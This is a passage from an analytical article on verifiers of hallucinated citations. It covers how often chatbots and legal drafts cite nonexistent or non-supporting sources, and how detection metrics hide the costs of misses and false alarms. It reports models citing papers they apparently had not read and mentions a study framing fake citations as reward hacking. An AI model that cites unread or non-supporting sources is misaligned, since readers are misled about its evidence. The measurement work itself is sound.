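The gap is much larger for programs. Fan and colleagues' checker agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of support judgements, so it disagreed about four times as often on support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) points out that earlier research on support used language models as judges without establishing that they could replace people.

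An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a verifier's errors are misses or false alarms, which affects how an editor would want to use it. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are unsupported and the verifier disagrees with the human judges on 12. If all 12 are misses, it catches 60% of the unsupported claims and raises no false alarms. If all 12 are false alarms, it catches every unsupported claim but wrongly flags 17% of the supported ones.

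Some disagreements have no clear answer. Liu and colleagues describe a brief in a housing case that cited a ruling on when landlords and local authorities must make accommodations for disabled people. The brief said an accommodation must not be merely for "the personal gain of the requester", where the ruling says "a developer". GPT-5 accepted this as a fair paraphrase. A stricter reader could object that the requester is often a disabled tenant, so the brief had widened the rule.

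Disagreement matters most when a flag can lead to a penalty. With s included, the earlier formula for reviewers who wrongly confirm a share w of false alarms, at a cost of a each, becomes

p > (r + w × a) / (s × m + w × a).

For the half-hour check with s = 80% and m = 150, the threshold is 25% if there are no wrongful rejections. With w = 5%, it rises to about 27% if a wrongful rejection makes the author spend an hour rewriting, and to 62.5% if it leads to a rejected paper and 40 hours of lost work.

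An author accused of inventing a source can often end the dispute by producing a copy. A copy doesn't help when both sides already have the source and disagree about what it means. A second reader can catch a careless mistake but can't make an ambiguous sentence clear. It therefore seems sensible for conferences to reject papers automatically only for nonexistent references, and to ask the authors about doubtful support.

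### Are unsupported claims more common than invented sources?

In chatbot answers they are far more common. Fan and colleagues asked models questions based on research papers and required a citation for each factual claim:

| Model | Claims with a failed reference | Claims the source didn't support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
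| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the bad references but left many unsupported claims. One reason is that the models often couldn't open the PDFs they found, so they may have cited papers they hadn't read.

These rates are a poor guide to other text because half of the questions concerned papers with at most 30 citations, newer models have replaced both models tested, and the labels come from the automatic checker. An author who has read the sources should do much better.

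Where unsupported claims really are this common, most flags can be correct even with a mediocre verifier. A verifier that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 15% of good citations has a precision of about 70% when 30% of citations are unsupported, compared with about 10% when 2% are.

Higher prevalence puts more citations above the threshold, though the threshold itself stays the same. At Opus 4.5's rate of 29.5%, the average citation exceeds the 25% threshold for a half-hour check, so an editor with unlimited time should read every source. For a paper with 40 references, that would take 20 hours, so in practice the verifier is mainly useful for deciding which sources to read first.

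Lawyers' drafts may fall in between. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The lowest rate of nonexistent or misnamed cases was 1.23%, from GPT-4o models released in mid-2024. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, had a rate of 6.57%. Neither figure includes real cases cited for claims they don't support.

### How well do models check legal citations?

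Liu and colleagues at Princeton also built a benchmark that tests both whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. It has 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty. A thousand excerpts come from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The researchers inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 are summaries of court decisions that language models wrote for an earlier study.

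GPT-5 checked the 390 excerpts in the test portion with access to web search and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. It kept a running list of what it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled, and could take up to 30 steps per excerpt.

| Error | Number in the benchmark | Caught by GPT-5 | How a person settles a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such case | 158 | 100% | Looks up the case |
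| Name and reference belong to different cases | 189 | 97.1% | Looks up the case |
| Wrong page | 177 | 18.2% | Opens the page, often in a paid database |
| One or two words of a quotation changed | 167 | 82.6% | Searches the decision for the words |
| Content misstated | 416 | 84.0% | Reads the decision |

GPT-5's overall detection rate was 82.8% and its precision was 47.6%, which gives an F1 score of 60.5%. The average of the rates in the table, weighted by the number of errors of each type, is about 78%. One likely reason is that the overall figure counts correct flags, so two flags on the same error can count twice.

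The 84.0% for misstated content may also overstate the model's ability. Of the 416 misstatements, 258 come from the model-written summaries, and 86% of those summaries were wrong, so a verifier could do well on them just by flagging every one. But GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

Without search, GPT-5 caught 63.1% of the errors with a precision of 42.9%, so better evidence improved both. But search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's detection rate from 45.5% to 65.3% while lowering its precision from 27.8% to 20.2%.

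The checking took a lot of work. GPT-5 averaged 16.9 steps per excerpt, and nearly half of its actions were searches inside decisions it had already found. It ran out of steps on 36.7% of the excerpts, which caused a quarter of its misses. The typical excerpt has two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000.

#### Where did the false alarms come from?

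Liu and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to gaps in CourtListener. The test set contains 129 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup can't find. GPT-5 flagged 31 of these, and Qwen3.5-27B flagged 85. GPT-5 more often tried other sources or left the citation undecided.

This explains only a small part of GPT-5's false alarms. The test portion should contain about 330 faulty citations, so at the reported detection rate and precision, GPT-5 would have raised about 300 false alarms, and 31 is roughly a tenth of that.

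Some apparent false alarms were correct. Liu and colleagues checked GPT-5's flags on case names, references and quotations and found 17 slips by the original lawyers, such as "587 U.S. 460" for "567 U.S. 460". They corrected those labels and marked another 22 passages as optional, so flagging one counts as correct but passing it doesn't count as a miss. In one of these passages, the question was whether "factchecking" is one word or two. Because the corrections started from GPT-5's flags, they probably favour it over the other models. Even so, more than half of its flags were wrong.

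The researchers didn't do the same for GPT-5's false alarms about page numbers and misstated content. False alarms about content take the longest to settle and are the most open to disagreement, so a count of them would be useful.

#### What would the flags cost a reader?

At a precision of 47.6%, a reader checks 2.1 flags for each real error. If each check takes half an hour, that is about an hour of reading per error found. But a quarter of the benchmark's citations are faulty. If 5% were faulty and the verifier's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 13%, and finding each error would take nearly four hours.

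A verifier should use different thresholds for different errors. It can flag doubtful quotations freely, because a person can search a decision for a quotation in a minute and courts have fined lawyers over invented ones. A page number that is off by three is rarely worth flagging, because the error wastes a few minutes of the reader's time at most, about as long as checking it would take. Liu and colleagues add that free databases lack the official page numbers, so a verifier without a paid subscription can't judge them and should report them as unchecked.

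Developers are already building tools that check whether a cited source supports the claim. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, an open-source program that extracts the case citations from a filing, then checks whether the cases are real and whether they support the text. It takes about eight minutes per document, not including the time a lawyer would need to read the flagged cases. The developers tested it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, but the announcement gives no detection rate or false-positive rate.

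### Should a clinician prefer an unnecessary flag?

Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, argue that an unnecessary flag is better than a missed hallucination when a clinician reviews the output. They tested nine ways of detecting false answers about images of the digestive tract, using 4,392 questions and five models that can read images. Their task differs from citation checking but raises a similar question, because the image is real and the answer may not match it.

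They suggest a threshold that catches 80% of the false answers, and expect acceptable precision from their best detector, ReXTrust. They don't report the precision at that threshold. They do report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random false answer a higher score than a random correct one. ReXTrust's AUC ranged from 79.9% to 93.0%. If its scores for correct and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a rough estimate is possible:

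| Model | Answers that are false | Estimated precision of flags | Estimated share of passed answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 96% | 42% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 74.0% | 86% | 47% |
| Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 82% | 15% |

The precision looks acceptable mainly because the models are wrong so often. Flagging every answer from MedGemma-4B would already give a precision of 76.5%. The last column is more worrying because, with two of these models, more than 40% of the answers the detector passed would still be false. A clinician would therefore need a lower threshold than Lawal and colleagues suggest, or a better model.

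So the data support heavy flagging for these models. They can't establish a general preference for it, because Lawal and colleagues didn't estimate the consequences of either error or test the detector with clinicians. An endoscopist can probably settle many of these flags quickly by looking at the image again, but checking a flag on a 40-page court decision would take much longer.

Some of the "false" answers are also debatable. Lingshu-32B answered "Colon" for an image of the cecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine. This answer is labeled a hallucination, though many people would call it imprecise. Lawal and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic labels may be unreliable in such borderline cases.

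### When is a flag too slow to be worth raising?

The threshold rises in proportion to the time a check takes. With a checker who recognises 80% of the errors:

| Time to settle a flag | Threshold if a miss costs 150 minutes | Threshold if a miss costs 1,500 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 30 minutes | 25% | 2.5% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 5% |
| 2 hours | Never flag | 10% |

For an ordinary citation in a journal article, the case for flagging when in doubt is already weak if each flag takes half an hour to check. If it takes an hour, the verifier should flag only citations that are more likely than not to be unsupported. For a precedent that could decide a court case, a 10% chance that it doesn't support the claim still justifies two hours of checking.

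A verifier can shorten some checks by quoting the relevant passage. For the claim about SimpleQA, it could show the sentence saying that the answers should not change over time. A person could then resolve the flag in about a minute, and the threshold for a miss that wastes 150 minutes would fall to 0.8%. The checker would still need to look for passages that the source qualifies elsewhere.

When a source contradicts a claim, the verifier can quote the passage for a person to check. But if the source never mentions the claim, there is no passage to quote, and the person may have to read the whole document to be sure. The verifier could therefore flag possible contradictions on slight suspicion, but flag missing support only when the chance of an error is above about 25%.

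## Which measures show whether a verifier errs on the right side?

Published tests often give a verifier a single score, such as an accuracy of 88% or an F1 of 0.89. An editor choosing between two verifiers needs to know how many fabrications each one misses, how many false alarms it raises and how much harm those errors do. Most single scores combine the two kinds of error and don't account for the harm.

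### What do the common scores leave out?

Take two invented verifiers and a test set of 100 fabricated and 100 grounded citations:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| F1 | 0.865 | 0.884 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so A and B tie. It is also uninformative when fabrications are rare. If 2% of citations are fabricated, a program that passes everything is right 98% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7, with its error rates on HALLMARK, would be right about 85% of the time.

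The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is

MCC = (C × P − F × M) / √[(C + F) × (C + M) × (P + F) × (P + M)],

where C is the number of fabrications caught, P the number of grounded citations passed, F the false alarms and M the misses. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and about 0 for one that guesses. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) summarises the case for it, which is mainly that it uses all four outcomes, while F1 ignores the grounded citations that a verifier rightly passes. But swapping F and M in the formula changes nothing, so the MCC can't show which error a verifier makes more often. A and B tie again.

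The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores separate fabricated citations from grounded ones, covers all possible thresholds at once, so it says nothing about the one in use. Three models that Kim and colleagues tested have almost the same AUC:

| Model | AUC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.744 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.741 | 89.6% | 62.3% |
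| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.739 | 50.0% | 10.0% |

A detector with a good AUC can also perform poorly at the low false-positive rates that a conference needs. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) lists an AUC of 0.876 for a detector by Naser that examines only the text of a reference, without looking anything up. A detector with that AUC might catch 75% of fabrications with no false alarms but be unable to tell the rest from grounded citations. Another with the same AUC might catch only 4% of fabrications at a false-positive rate of 1%.

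### Is beta the cost ratio?

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. Its general form has a parameter, beta, that shifts the weight towards recall. *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019) gives the formula:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

It is tempting to set beta to the cost ratio, so that an editor with R = 9 would use F9. To see why this fails, rewrite the formula in counts:

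F-beta = (1 + β²) × fabrications caught / (β² × all fabrications + all flags).

Suppose a lower threshold catches one more fabrication and raises k more false alarms. The top of the fraction grows by 1 + β² and the bottom by 1 + k. The score stays the same if the ratio of these two increases equals the score itself, which happens when

k = (1 + β²) / F − 1.

So F-beta in effect treats one miss as k false alarms, and k depends on the score the verifier already has:

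| Current score | False alarms per miss under F1 | Under F2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 24 |

The lower the F-beta score, the more false alarms one extra catch can offset. Prevalence also changes this trade-off because it changes the score. Opus 4.7 has an F1 of 0.89 on HALLMARK's development set, and at that score a miss counts as about 1.2 false alarms. At 2% prevalence, the same error rates give an F1 of 0.19, and a miss counts as about 9.4 false alarms. A fixed beta therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed R. The editor who chose F9 would be counting each miss as at least 81 false alarms.

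### What happens on a balanced test set?

A verifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, b. Its score is therefore

F-beta = (1 + β²) × b / (β² × b + 1).

In HALLMARK's development set, 54.2% of the entries are fabricated, so flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.70 and an F2 of about 0.86. The F2 and 2% columns below follow from the published rates:

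| | F1 | F2 | Difficulty-weighted F1 | F1 at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

A program that does no checking has a higher F1 score than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise language model in the comparison. It also has a higher F2 score than every language model in the main comparison except Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

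HALLMARK's difficulty-weighted F1 gives each bad reference a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to how hard a person would find it to check, while every false alarm has a weight of 1. A verifier that flagged everything would outscore ten of the twelve language models on this measure. Kim and colleagues warn that heavy flagging can inflate it and recommend reading the MCC alongside it. The MCC helps in extreme cases. Four small Qwen models flag nearly every entry and have F1 scores of about 0.70, but their MCCs are all below 0.1.

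Prevalence can also reverse a ranking. Opus is far ahead of Gemini by F1 on the development set, but behind it at 2% prevalence. A developer who tunes a verifier for F1 or F2 on a balanced set is therefore likely to choose a threshold that is too low for ordinary use, unless R is very high.

A classifier's precision can be much lower in use than on a balanced test. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a type of ocean wave in satellite radar images and sends its detections to experts. Its precision was 79.4% on a balanced test but 19.2% in use, where about one image in twenty shows such a wave.

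A test set with a realistic share of positives gave a closer estimate of precision after deployment than balanced data did, but the estimate was still too high. The team's improved model had a precision of 99.6% on balanced data, 92.7% at the realistic share, and 79.4% after deployment. The deployed model found 67% of the waves, below the team's target of at least 80%. The live images were harder to classify than those in the test.

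### Which measures take the costs into account?

The most direct measure is the expected cost. With one false alarm as the unit, the average cost per citation is

expected cost = b × (1 − detection rate) × R + (1 − b) × false-positive rate.

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, argues that expected cost is better than F-beta and the MCC because it follows from basic statistical principles and can fit any application. Ferrer notes that statistics courses teach it but machine-learning papers rarely use it. Expected cost requires a value for R, which editors often don't know, but F1 and accuracy also imply a value, even though nobody chose it.

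A second measure is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. If an editor's staff can clear 500 false alarms among 100,000 citations, the limit is 0.5%, and the best verifier catches the most fabrications at that rate. The measure requires scores with an adjustable threshold and a large set of grounded citations. HALLMARK's development set has 513, so a rate of 0.5% would mean two or three false alarms, too few to compare verifiers reliably.

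Net benefit comes from decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for medical prediction models. In the terms used here,

net benefit = (fabrications caught − false alarms / R) / citations checked.

The usual formula multiplies the false alarms by the odds at the threshold p, p / (1 − p), which equal 1 / R when p is 1 / (1 + R).

The table applies these measures to verifiers A and B, per 1,000 citations at 2% prevalence. It also assumes that B has adjustable scores, and that raising its threshold until it flags 5% of grounded citations lowers its detection rate to 85%:

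| | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Cost, R = 9 | Cost, R = 50 | Net benefit, R = 9 | Net benefit, R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 85 | 249 | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| B | 95% | 20% | 205 | 246 | −2.8 | 15.1 |
| B, higher threshold | 85% | 5% | **76** | **199** | **11.6** | **16.0** |
| No verifier | 0% | 0% | 180 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 980 | 980 | −88.9 | 0.4 |

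If R is 9, A's cost is less than half of B's, even though the two have the same accuracy and MCC. B's net benefit is negative, which means it is worse than using no verifier. If R is 50, the two costs are almost equal.

When both verifiers have a false-positive rate of 5%, B catches more fabrications than A. So B is better at telling fabricated citations from grounded ones, and its poor result at R = 9 comes from its threshold. B is the better choice for an editor who can adjust the threshold; otherwise, A is.

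Expected cost and net benefit always rank verifiers in the same order. Net benefit is sometimes easier to interpret. At R = 9, for example, using A is worth as much as catching 10.6 fabrications per 1,000 citations with no false alarms. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, and so over a range of R. An editor who thinks R is between 5 and 20 can use the curve to check whether one verifier is best throughout that range. If one is, the exact value of R doesn't matter.

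Both formulas count only errors. If a person also has to check the correct flags, the formulas should count all flags instead of only false alarms, and R becomes the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a check.

### What can the published tests show?

AtomGPT, a web platform for scientific AI, has a reference checker that compares citations with records in Semantic Scholar. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla and colleagues gave it the 100 fabricated references that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS papers. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". They report a detection rate of 94%, or 66% if "partial" doesn't count as a detection.

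The test included no grounded references, so it can't show how often the checker raises false alarms. Neralla and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a tool flagging every citation would have scored perfectly. For the same reason, the test can't settle the choice between 94% and 66%. If "partial" counts as a flag for fabricated references, it must also count as one for real references, which could easily receive it. The checker's score is 60% title, 25% authors and 15% journal, and if the journal is missing, the title's score is used in its place. A real paper with a perfect title match, no journal and badly garbled author names would get 75 out of 100, which is "partial".

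GPTZero's tool flagged all 100 fabrications in the test before a person confirmed them, so the test leaves out any that the tool missed.

Shmatko and Esau report GPTZero tests that measured both errors. The tool caught 49 of the 52 fakes in the difficult set (94.2%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 419 published references. The 95% confidence intervals are 84% to 99% for the detection rate on such difficult citations and 0.06% to 1.7% for the false-positive rate.

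That second range is wide enough to change the decision. With a detection rate of 94.2% and 2% prevalence, precision would be 97% at the low end of the range and 53% at the high end. At 0.04% prevalence, roughly the rate GPTZero found at NeurIPS, precision would be 39% at the low end and 2% at the high end. Shmatko and Esau's claim of a false-positive rate below 1% may well be right, but 419 references are too few to establish it.

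References from published papers are also fairly easy to confirm. In the difficult set, the tool's precision of 96.1% corresponds to two wrong flags among the 46 citations that were not fake, a false-positive rate of about 4%. That is nine times the rate on the published references, though this estimate is based on only two errors.

Khajavi and colleagues give no false-positive rate in their main results for CITECHECK. They chose its thresholds to maximise a weighted F1 and report 88.9% accuracy on a test set divided about equally among accurate references, real works with wrong details, and invented works. If the test portion had the same mix as the full benchmark, their published scores are consistent with any false-positive rate from roughly 5% to 15%. At 2% prevalence, that range means about 50 to 150 false alarms per 1,000 citations.

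The comparison of five free tools in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* is more informative because Badalova and Mayr print all four outcomes for each tool. Anyone can then calculate the other measures:

| Tool | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97.0% | 50.7% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| CheckIfExist | 93.9% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Hallucinator | 87.9% | 39.4% | 0.64 | 0.45 |
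| HalRef | 72.7% | 74.6% | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 54.5% | 28.2% | 0.51 | 0.25 |

RefChecker and Hallucinator have the same MCC and nearly the same F1, but RefChecker misses fewer problematic references and flags more real ones. At 2% prevalence, Hallucinator has the lower expected cost up to an R of about 61, and RefChecker has the lower cost above that. If R is below about 22, an editor would do better using none of the five tools. Accuracy partly reflects this, since passing all 104 references would have been right 68.3% of the time, more often than four of the tools were.

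These figures are rough. Hallucinator's false-positive rate could be from 28% to 52%, and 26 of the 33 problematic references come from a single document. Some of the 33 cite real works with the wrong authors or venue, so the detection rates cover these errors as well as fabrications.

### How much depends on the definition of a hallucinated citation?

If a verifier flags a reference that lists a real paper under the wrong conference, a copy editor would call the flag a catch, but it would be a false alarm to an author whose submission is rejected for fabrication as a result.

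Kim and colleagues measured how much this matters. Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types describe a real work inaccurately: a wrong venue, a preprint cited as a conference paper, a shortened author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. On the second public test set, these account for 139 of the 519 bad references. The researchers scored 20 verifiers and configurations in three ways. The table shows the two that led under at least one of them. The pipeline is the earlier one that combines bibtex-updater with Sonnet 4.6:

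| A flag on a real work with wrong details | Pipeline: MCC | Pipeline: false-positive rate | bibtex-updater: MCC | bibtex-updater: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as correct | **0.941** | 5.8% | 0.738 | 8.0% |
| Is left out | **0.936** | 5.8% | 0.845 | 8.0% |
| Counts as a false accusation | 0.668 | about 35% | **0.688** | about 24% |

In the last row, the pipeline loses first place because it flags 99.3% of the references that cite real works with wrong details, while bibtex-updater flags 59.7%. The scoring change alters the rank of 16 of the 20 configurations. Gemini 2.5 Pro rises from thirteenth to tenth because it flags only a quarter of these references. Both leading tools are the researchers' own.

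Even under the last definition, the MCC doesn't show which of the two is better. The pipeline still catches about 99% of references to nonexistent works, compared with 93% for bibtex-updater. If R is high enough, the additional catches would outweigh the pipeline's extra false accusations.

Other researchers define hallucinated references differently. Denny and colleagues don't count a reference as hallucinated for omitting authors or a venue, as long as the rest is correct and identifies the work. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. ICML's instructions exclude swapped authors from the definition. Flagging every swapped author list would therefore be correct under the 2026 paper's rule but would produce false alarms under ICML's.

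Artificial test cases can make a verifier seem better at flagging errors than it is. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on surface features, such as the number of authors and the length of each field. It caught 47% of the references to real works with wrong details in the development set, at a false-positive rate of 4.5%, without looking anything up. They had produced most of those references by altering real entries, which left traces that a genuine mistake might not have.

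#### Who decided which references were fabricated?

A test's scores are reliable only if its labels are accurate, and the labels are often wrong in ways that favour heavy flagging. If the test labels a real paper as fabricated, a verifier that wrongly flags the paper is scored as correct.

This happened in HALLMARK's development set. An audit found that 27 entries labelled as hallucinated were real papers. Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and Opus 4.7 had flagged 8, so the old labels would have given Sonnet 11 more undeserved catches than Opus. Kim and colleagues corrected the labels before computing the published results.

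Using language models to check the labels would not have revealed the problem. Kim and colleagues gave three models 80 fabricated citations found in real papers and 52 real papers that had once been mislabeled as fabricated. The majority verdict was right for 97.5% of the fabrications but only 32.7% of the real papers.

Database checks aren't a safe substitute either. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, automated verification agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't tell a nonexistent work from one that its sources didn't cover. Naser's text-only detector has a high AUC, but according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, its labels come from the matching rule of Naser's audit, so the AUC partly measures how well the detector predicts failed database matches.

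### What should a test report state?

With the following information, an editor could work out which verifier suits a particular journal or court:

- The number of citations caught, missed, wrongly flagged and rightly passed, with the unresolved ones listed separately.
- Confidence intervals for the detection rate and the false-positive rate.
- The definition of a fabricated citation, and separate results for nonexistent works and for real works with wrong details.
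- The source of the fabricated and grounded citations, including how many are recent, obscure or not in English, and who checked the labels.
- The threshold or prompt, the data used to choose it, and the date and version of any hosted model.
- The expected cost or net benefit at a few stated values of prevalence and R, beside the results of flagging nothing and flagging everything.

Unresolved cases need their own count because failed lookups or model calls can distort the rates. DeepSeek-R1's measured false-positive rate fell from 62% on HALLMARK's development set to 32% on the second test set, but 180 of its 831 calls on the second set failed, and the scoring left them out.

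Pinelo and colleagues would add a result from actual use. For a citation verifier, precision in use is easy to record, since people check the flags anyway. The detection rate is much harder to measure. If a verifier catches 90% of fabrications at 2% prevalence, only about one passed citation in 470 is fabricated, and finding ten of them would take nearly 400 hours at five minutes per citation checked. An editor could instead add known fabrications to the citations being checked and count how many the verifier flags. This takes little work, but it measures the detection rate only for the kinds of fabrication the editor thought to plant.
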